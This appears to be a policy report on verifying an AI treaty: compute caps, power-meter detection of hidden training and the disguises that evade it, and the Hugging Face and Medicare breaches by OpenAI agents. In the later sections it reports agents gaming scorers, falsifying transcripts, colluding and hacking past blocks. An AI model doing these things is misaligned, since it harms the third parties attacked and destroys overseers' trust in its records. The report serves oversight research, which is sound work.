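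For smaller sites, the verifier has to follow the chips from the factory. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could count new chips at the source and track each one to a declared site. Chips that have already been sold would be much harder to account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower number would fill a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each. Sales records might show who first bought those chips, but not where they went.

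A state might also spread one training run over many small sites. MIRI's draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, and bans research into training methods that would make distributed runs easier. The definition closes a legal loophole, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

The remaining way to detect a secret project is through its engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Suppose each person had a 2% chance per year of reporting it. With 100 people involved, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 87%, and with 30 it would be about 45%. This assumes that each person decides independently, which is optimistic, because a state would choose people it trusted, watch them closely and perhaps threaten their families. MIRI's draft tries to make reports more likely by offering whistleblowers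 and their families asylum, and by making retaliation against them a breach of the treaty.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise set the cap above what a hidden site of 1,000 chips could reach in a reasonable time. At 40% utilization, such a site performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A cap above that would be easier to verify, but it would allow models that MIRI considers too dangerous, and those models would become more capable as algorithms improved.

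### The case for limiting capability

If the fear is that a model will help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, it seems natural to ban models that can do those things. Such a rule would target the harm directly, covering a small, efficient model that falls below a compute cap and allowing a huge model that only forecasts the weather. MIRI's draft needs special exemptions for self-driving cars and medical technology because a FLOP limit applies regardless of what a model does.

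Even Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability. They chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it has been trained. Scher and Thiergart give a similar reason in MIRI's earlier report on verification. They thought that states would ideally approve each development based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They found this too hard to define with current knowledge, so they used a compute threshold as a proxy.

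A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run in advance and stay under a compute cap, but no one can tell whether a model will exceed a capability limit until it exists and can be tested. If it exceeds the limit, the state already has a model the treaty forbids. Inspectors can demand that the state delete the weights, but they can't easily prove that no copy survives. A developer might also exceed the limit unintentionally. Testing checkpoints during training would reduce how far a model overshoots the limit, but only for runs the inspectors know about.

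The result also depends on elicitation. Under a clause forbidding any model that can complete The Last Ones, AISI's practice attack on a corporate network, Claude Mythos Preview would be forbidden if testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, but permitted if they allowed 10 million. The parties would have to agree on the token budget, the agent software, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as a breach. A compute cap also needs definitions, such as the rules in MIRI's draft for counting low-precision arithmetic, but the parties can settle those before a run begins.

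New elicitation methods can also raise a model's score after it has been tested, so a state could breach a capability limit without having done anything. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to keep track of new methods. A compute limit doesn't have this problem, because the number of operations in a past training run doesn't change.

Even a reliable score may not show whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that failing a test for a dangerous ability is stronger evidence of safety than passing is of danger. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice build a weapon, but one that can answer them might not be much help either. Righetti suggests starting from results that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could do the work with the model's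 help. A treaty body would need persuasive evidence before accusing a government, but such a trial takes time, and few states would wait for it while a rival's model was in use. His point about failures also assumes that the model performed as well as it could, which an inspector can't take for granted.

### Compute as the trigger for tests

The conditional treaty combines the two approaches. It uses a compute threshold to select models for audit, then uses the audits to determine what happens to them. Scholefield and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier research, call the threshold an "initial filter". MIRI's draft is broadly similar for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where inspectors review the plans and can test the resulting models. The drafts differ mainly on runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's would forbid them, while the conditional treaty would allow a run of any size if the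 institutes judged the risks acceptable.

A trigger is easier to adapt to better algorithms than a ban is. A ban set too low stops harmless work, so there will always be pressure to keep it high. Because a trigger set too low only causes unnecessary tests, the treaty body could set it well below the level it considered dangerous, then use results from the smallest models it tested to decide when to lower it further.

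The audits would create a heavy workload. A trigger of 10^24 FLOP would have covered between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025, while AISI, probably the most experienced of the institutes, had studied a little over 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The audits would also cover governance as well as models. Scholefield and colleagues take the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of safety culture as an example for the governance audit. In those reviews, visiting experts read a nuclear plant's documents and interview its staff about their attitudes to risk. AISI has published little work of that kind.

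Under the conditional treaty, states would also have to trust one another's institutes. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to do the most sensitive tests, which require security clearances and deep access, only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. Allies might manage that, but rivals would have to do it too. China would have to take an American agency's word that an American model was safe, and vice versa, and China isn't a member of the Network. An inspected state could instead let foreign testers into a secure room with its model, but that would bring back the problems of espionage and of proving which model they were testing.

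The institutes would also need the power to pause development, which neither AISI nor CAISI has today. Compliance with an order to pause would also have to be verified. In effect, the order is a compute limit of zero on one project. Inspectors would need to confirm that the training had stopped, that it hadn't resumed on the declared chips under another name, and that nobody had copied the half-trained weights to a site the inspectors didn't know about.

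## Detecting hidden training from electric power

An inspector who has found a data centre must also find out what its chips are doing. The operator could falsify its logs, but power use is harder to fake. Every operation on a chip uses energy, and an inspector can clamp a meter around a supply cable without reading any of the operator's data. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying a chip's work from its power use was "likely difficult" when the opponent was a state. Experiments in 2026 gave more encouraging results, although the only test of a whole data centre was a simulation. Metering also works only at sites that inspectors know about.

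### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a large training run, thousands of chips work through their share of the examples at close to full power and calculate how the weights should change. The chips then exchange their results so that they can all apply the same update. They draw less power during the exchange because they spend much of it waiting. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the length of this cycle at about one second. In the published measurements behind its model, the computing phase fills 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

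No chip can start the next round until the slowest has finished, so the chips' dips in power coincide and add up. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, so a 30% drop would cut the load by about 2 megawatts once a second. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

Inference has no such shared beat. Users' requests arrive at irregular times, and the servers add requests to the batch and remove them at every step. Separate copies of a model don't wait for one another either, so their power fluctuations partly cancel. The combined swing of N machines grows in proportion to N if they run in step, but only as √N if they run independently. For 10,000 machines, that is 10,000 times the swing of one machine when they are in step and 100 times when they are independent. A bigger training run should therefore stand out more clearly.

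### A simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. One large job took 90% of the power used for AI, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The large job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. The detector had to use five minutes of power readings, taken at the site's supply, to tell which it was.

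Real training runs don't keep perfect time. An overheated chip or a congested network link can slow every step for anything from seconds to hours, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses the signal. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a frequency as it drifts:

1. Cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each, and measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (cycles per second).
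2. Compare each frequency with the median for its frame, so that a general change in the load doesn't look like a rhythm.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame so that together they form the strongest path, with a penalty for every jump between neighbouring frames.
4. Flag the five minutes if the path's average score is above a threshold that only 1% of simulations without the large training run exceed.

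There are about 10^49 possible paths, but a standard technique called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, this tracker detected every run whose frequency wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 hertz, the largest wander simulated. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those that wandered by 0.4 hertz. The tracker's detection rate stayed within 4 percentage points of the theoretical best for this data.

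A fairly ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A typical billing meter, which records every 15 or 30 minutes, would miss the rhythm.

### Hiding from the meter, and what it costs

The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise the training, at 46 settings in all. At 43 settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the five-minute windows. Only one strategy hid a large share of the windows, and a stronger version of it, tested separately, hid 73%.

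A serious training run lasts for days or months, so inspectors can combine weak evidence over time. For each five-minute window, the researchers calculated p, the fraction of training-free windows that scored at least as high. They then multiplied a running total by 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 1, the least suspicious value, halves it.

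If no hidden training is taking place, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is

∫₀¹ 1/(2√p) dp = 1.

A total that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the inspectors watch. This assumes that one window's result doesn't affect the next. If the inspectors raise the alarm at 1,000, the chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 0.1%. The simulations produced three false alarms in 2,000 training-free days, which is roughly consistent with this limit. An obvious training run could set off the alarm after ten minutes, because two windows that rank above all 5,000 comparison windows are enough.

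Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer probably wouldn't catch many of the rest, because for nearly all of them the evidence wasn't growing on average.

The disguise made the model learn less from each example, though it didn't slow the chips down. When the researchers trained a small language model with 30 million weights, the strongest disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text by 93%. Tuning the training settings to suit that disguise reduced the extra compute only to 81%. The other form of the strategy needed 267% more compute, and the day-long test caught every run that used it within six hours.

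This is a lot of extra compute, but a state might accept the penalty. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate used in the previous section, needing 93% more compute cancels out about seven months of algorithmic progress, and needing 267% more cancels out about fourteen. A government that believed its rivals had stopped could decide that a seven-month delay was acceptable. The 93% and 267% figures also come from a model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so nobody knows whether a real breach would need as much extra compute.

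A more basic limitation is that the tracker detects a regular cycle but can't identify its cause. Bulk inference jobs and a chip's own power management can produce a similar cycle, and permitted training produces one too. MIRI's draft treaty would allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, but the tracker can't measure a run's size.

### Reading single chips

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether measurements from single chips can reveal training. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from nine chip models and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. It was right about whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time, and wrongly flagged 3.06%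 of other work as training.

They then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier for five rounds, covering 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been trained on a disguise, it caught every later use of it. Its detection rate against the hardest unfamiliar disguises was between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari think that defenders have the structural advantage, partly because training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can spread that energy out or do less training, but can't avoid using energy to update the weights.

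All of this assumes that the readings are genuine, but they reach the inspector through software that a hostile operator controls. The tamper-resistant hardware that would protect them doesn't exist yet.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping an external probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. The probe took ten million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. It also detected at least 99% of the training under three of four disguises, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It detected 48% to 88% under the fourth, and at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change. They wrote that rule for a disguise they already knew about, and inspectors might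 not know which disguise to look for. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier must be trained on examples of what it is meant to detect, and a cheating state would choose a disguise that inspectors hadn't seen. Scher and Thiergart had suggested instead recording the permitted work on the operator's own chips and flagging any activity that departs from the recordings. Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026).

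Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of reading users' prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The undeclared work included ordinary training and training disguised in five ways. A program learned to recognize declared work from 25 features of the current in each five-second window, without being given any examples of training.

Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows from separate recordings of declared work exceeded. The monitor then checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

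On the test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that he scored, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay was 3 seconds, excluding 47 bursts that began when an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. All the bursts used the same disguise, but in separate tests on windows of current, the method flagged at least 99.9% of training under each of the five disguises.

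The method is only as good as its recordings. Kimpson spoiled them in several ways to see what would happen.

| Recordings of declared work | Detection of hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Would inspectors notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 bursts | One in 8.8 hours | Not applicable |
| Idle time left out | An alarm was already on for 164 of the 188 bursts | Almost constant when the chip was idle | Yes |
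| Idle time used to set the threshold, but left out of what the program learned | None of the 188 bursts | None | No |
| Training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold | The hardest disguised run went undetected | None | No |

The failures in the last two rows are the dangerous ones, because the broken monitor raises no more alarms than a working one. An operator could cause the failure in the last row by training a model while the inspectors were recording. Inspectors could run some training themselves to check that the monitor responds. Undisguised training would expose the fault in the third row but not the one in the fourth, where the monitor still flagged more than 99% of such training. The test training therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

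The inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings and know for certain what the chip was doing. They would also need to record on several days, because when the program had recordings from only one day, it flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often would need a new recording for every kind of work it declares.

Inspectors who use classifiers still need to know what the permitted work is. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. One detected the hidden training in the three hardest runs but flagged all of the prompt-reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading but completely missed the hardest hidden run. Inspectors using either program as published could not have known which failure to expect.

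### False alarms across a whole site

A false-alarm rate that looks low in an experiment can still produce more alarms than inspectors can investigate. The simulated data-centre meter wrongly flags 1% of its five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so one site would produce about three false alarms a day, and a hundred sites would produce nearly 300.

Adding up the evidence over time largely solves this. If inspectors restarted the day-long test every morning at a hundred sites, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 36 or 37 false alarms a year. An inspectorate could investigate one every ten days, but it would have to ask a government for an explanation each time.

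The problem is worse when every chip has its own monitor. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, if each alarm goes to the inspectors separately. This estimate is very rough because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour, and the alarm came during the idle time. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating replies, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 busy chips. The real figure could also be far lower.

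Inspectors would presumably pool the chips' alarms and respond only when many went off together. If each chip's alarm were falsely on 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten of the 10,000 alarms would be on at any moment. That number would almost never reach 50 by chance, so a hidden training run on several hundred chips would be obvious.

But the chips may not be independent. If the operator updates its software or launches a new model, every chip's current could change at once for an innocent reason. Nobody has tested pooling on real chips.

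### How much computing the energy could have paid for

To check a compute limit, inspectors need to know how much computing was done, as well as whether hidden training took place. They could estimate the amount by dividing the total energy used by the energy used per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows why this gives a poor estimate. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of differences in numerical precision. Even at 16-bit precision, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

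Inspectors have to accept any explanation within that range. If the declared work was cheap but could have been expensive, the difference might have paid for hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + uncertainty about background energy] ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits, the worst case is hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because less precise operations run faster. This cautious upper bound assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. But in runs on an A100, the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

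Inspectors could rerun the declared work on their own hardware to measure how much electricity it really uses. That lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if they also know the clock speed of the operator's chips. No method for measuring that speed is ready to use, and without it the bound stays near 1. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's background power, the bound falls to 0.059.

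Even that would be too loose for a strict treaty. If the same fraction held for a site with 10,000 H100-class chips, training hidden in the unexplained 5.9% could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. This is only an indication of scale, because the researchers measured one chip at a time and offer no formula for a whole site.

### Rerunning pieces of declared training

Both power methods take it for granted that the declared work really happened. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check that. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme has four parts:

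1. While they work, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, its settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their snapshots and ask for the transcript that accounts for them.
4. The inspectors pick random pieces of the transcript, rerun the training from one checkpoint, and see whether they arrive at the next.

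A developer who had used the chips for something else would have to invent a transcript that held up wherever the inspectors looked.

Random sampling keeps the cost down, as it would for checks on randomly chosen servers. If a fraction p of the pieces are false, the chance that n independent choices include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 10% of the pieces are false, rerunning 22 of them gives about a 90% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, inspectors need to rerun about 230 for the same chance. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP divided into 10,000 equal pieces, rerunning 230 would take 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a week on 1,000 H100-class chips at 40% of their top speed.

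The formula holds only if a rerun always exposes a false piece. But rounding makes the same training produce slightly different weights on different hardware, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. If a rerun caught a false piece only half the time, 230 reruns would give a 68% chance of detection instead of 90%. The state must also hand over a fixed transcript before it learns which pieces the inspectors will choose.

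The same arithmetic could reduce the number of probes needed. If a hidden run used 5% of a site's chips, 90 probes on randomly chosen chips would cover at least one of those chips 99% of the time. But the operator can see a probe on a cable and keep the hidden run away from it. Inspectors would have to move the probes without warning, or at least convince the operator that they might.

Scher and Thiergart combine such checks into "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what each chip did, inspectors verify it partly by rerunning workloads, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a breach. An H100-class chip running at 40% of its top speed takes about 694,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. A site with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out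 an illegal run completed in that month. For a run spread over a year, they would have to account for 99% or more, as calculated in the previous section.

They also suggest making hidden training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. A site could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they would not need to see the operator's code.

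### What remains undemonstrated at data-centre scale

No published study has put an independent meter on a real data centre and tried to find training that the operator was hiding. The simulation's model of training relies on published measurements, but it could not be checked against a full facility because companies keep those records private. The inference model had to be constructed for the simulation. If real inference is more regular than in this model, the false-alarm rate would rise.

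Experiments on one chip can't fill this gap, because the large drop in power appears only when many chips work together. On a single A100, which had no other chips to exchange results with, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure several chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. Kimpson's H200 study used a model with only 168 million weights and tested five disguises that did not adapt to the monitor.

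The position of the meter also matters. Some data centres may install batteries or other equipment to smooth their load for the grid, and a meter on the grid side of that equipment could miss the regular swings in power that training causes. The inspectors would then need a second meter closer to the chips.

All the hardware measurements in these studies come from Nvidia products, but an agreement with China would probably have to cover Chinese chips too.

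### The skills this work needs

Most of this work is unfamiliar to people who test what models can do. Their software records every message and score, but an inspector with a power meter has to recover a weak signal from someone else's equipment.

| Task | Skill | Closest experience among evaluation staff |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a meter and put it in the right place | Electrical metering and power engineering | Little |
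| Find a drifting rhythm in a noisy load | Signal processing | Statistics, but mainly of success rates |
| Stop the operator from altering the meter or its data | Seals, tamper-evident hardware and signed readings | Isolating dangerous code and keeping audit trails |
| Rerun pieces of a training run | Large-scale training engineering | Hosting models and training them further |
| Decide when the evidence justifies an alarm | Statistics | Judging results from a few attempts |
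| Try to defeat the detector before a state does | Adversarial testing | Exercises such as the sandbagging game |

The institutes have most to offer on the last two rows. Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds of disguise and detection resemble the contest between AISI's red and blue teams, and a power-monitoring team would benefit from people who had worked on either team. For the first three rows, an inspectorate would do better to recruit electrical engineers, hardware security specialists and perhaps astronomers, since Kimpson had already worked on gravitational-wave searches that use the same tracking method.

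Nuclear specialists would also be useful. Kimpson likens the recordings of declared work to the template in warhead verification. Inspectors there compare each warhead with a reference item, and the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine.

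## The Hugging Face investigation and limits on deployed systems

Power meters might reveal hidden training, but a treaty could also restrict what a state does with a finished model. Inspectors checking such a limit would have to find out what running systems had done, often weeks earlier. The closest public example is an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another, so investigators had to establish which of them had crossed those limits and what they had done.

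### From the attack to the reports

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced the intrusion on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's staff analysed within hours using AI. The log showed what the attackers had done, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

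According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside the company's research network on 19 July. At first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies could identify the attacker by combining their evidence. OpenAI (2026) made a public statement on 21 July. Its technical report and an independent one came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

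OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. On 27 June an alert led its responders to a test in which agents were passing messages to one another, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July another alert led them to an internal server that agents had taken over. OpenAI took the server offline and made some repairs, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A treaty that relied on an operator's alarms could fail in the same way if the people who received them didn't understand what they meant.

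METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring software. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for material that would help with the tasks, including solutions. Investigators of a treaty breach could expect similar disagreements about motive, with much more at stake.

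### The records METR saw

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI supplied both main sets of records: a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. METR could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

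METR then tested how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it judged that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which let METR check its reconstructed timeline.

An inspectorate should copy these checks, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and relying on the operator for both is a bigger problem when the operator is a hostile state. The state could remove the same agents from both sets, and every remaining message would still match a transcript. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's log, so an inspector who distrusted the operator would want to compare the transcripts with that log first.

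### What METR could not check

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before the work began. These didn't include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the planned repairs would work. METR also didn't examine whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else. The period under review ended on 13 July, before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR couldn't run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

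The records were not fully reliable. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to falsify them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, METR found clear evidence that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. METR also thought it unlikely, but possible, that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. Arms inspectors are used to suspecting the operator of tampering with evidence, but in this case the systems under investigation had tampered with it.

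Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. METR therefore delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given misleading answers. Inspectors could reduce that risk by using another developer's model, if its safeguards allowed the work. When Hugging Face tried to analyze its attack logs with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests, and it had to use GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines.

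OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges considering whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its findings. On the forum LessWrong, a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary.

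According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for a deeper investigation that would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised, could at least start at once, whereas METR arrived 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

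### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system in June, and the government didn't learn of it for almost three months. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent got around restrictions after the Medicare statistics portal blocked some of its requests, and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said that the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

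The agent first entered the portal on 18 June. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing misbehaviour by its models. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* noted. The message went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to tell the country's cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

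OpenAI took 54 of the 84 days to notice the breach and the other 30 to tell anyone in the Australian government. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A treaty could shorten that delay with a reporting deadline and a contact point staffed around the clock. A deadline wouldn't shorten the first delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. A state that had broken a limit on purpose might never report it, even with a deadline.

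### Why a test before release goes out of date

A capability test examines one version of a model in one set-up, and the operator can change almost everything about that set-up later. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version, tools, users and setting that the evaluators examined. Like Brundage and colleagues, they want a new review after each major change and continued checks after deployment.

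The July agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI thinks those safeguards would have detected the attack. If so, a test of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed little about what the same model did in the research network. An operator could also pass a test with safeguards on and then switch them off. Fine-tuning can make a model do things it used to refuse, and new tools can let it take actions it couldn't take before. New users may also ask for things the testers never tried.

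Running more copies of an agent makes it more likely that at least one will get past a limit. Suppose each agent working alone had a 0.1% chance of finding a way. Ten test attempts would almost certainly all fail, but with 1,200 agents there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded, and it could then tell the others how. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

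More attempts before release can't fully solve this. Evaluators would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that one agent's success rate was below 0.1%, and those tests still wouldn't measure what agents can do together.

### Limits a treaty might set on deployment

Baker and colleagues give the example of a possible rule that would let a state deploy a powerful model widely only after tests had shown that the risks were manageable. Inspectors could check compliance using dated test reports and a fingerprint of the tested weights, if they could compare that fingerprint with the model in use. Checking limits on how the model is used would require other evidence.

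| What the treaty limits | Example of a checkable claim | Evidence inspectors would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only organisations on an agreed list have access | Identity checks, access logs, attempts by inspectors to sign up | An approved user can pass on access |
| Copies | The state never runs more than 10,000 agents at once | Chips in use, total output, records of each agent's run | One loaded copy of the weights can serve many agents |
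| Tools | No agent connects to computers outside the site | Tool records, compared with traffic leaving the site | An agent may falsify its tool records |
| Purposes | Nobody uses the model to attack foreign networks | Samples of requests and answers, reports from victims | Attackers and defenders may send the same request |

A limit on what a deployed system may be used for would probably be the hardest to check. The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from the attacker, and an inspector reading the same requests might not be able to either. The inspector would also need to know who sent the requests and what happened next, and the evidence of what happened next may be on a computer in another country.

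A limit on copies needs a better unit than the number of copies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the engineering paper from June 2026, assumes in its worst-case estimates that a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second. If an agent produces 50 tokens a second, 1,200 agents would need only about 30 chips. A large model could easily need ten times as many, but even 300 chips is a small installation. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for the use of thousands of chips over several months, but a state could carry out a serious attack with far less.

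None of these limits could be enforced on a model whose weights are public.

### Keeping the weights at a known site

Limits on users, tools and copies all fail if the state can take the weights to another site and run them there. Inspectors would have to confirm that the weights stay where the state declared them. They could guard the exits, inspect every cable and keep an inventory of storage devices, which are all familiar tasks for people who guard sensitive sites.

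But even a cooperative owner can lose track of its models. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work on the family of research models behind the attack and locked away the weights. It then found another version that had been in light use, and shut it down on 29 July. A state could also store a copy elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

The loss of privacy is fairly small. Inspectors would learn the layout of the site and something about its operations, but they wouldn't need to read anyone's messages or see the weights.

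### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A site that serves users has to let data in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway device that makes a permanent record of this traffic without showing its contents to the inspectors. It would work as follows:

1. All data entering or leaving the site passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers to which both sides have contributed. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't signal by varying the gaps between them.
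3. It fingerprints the contents with a cryptographic hash and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
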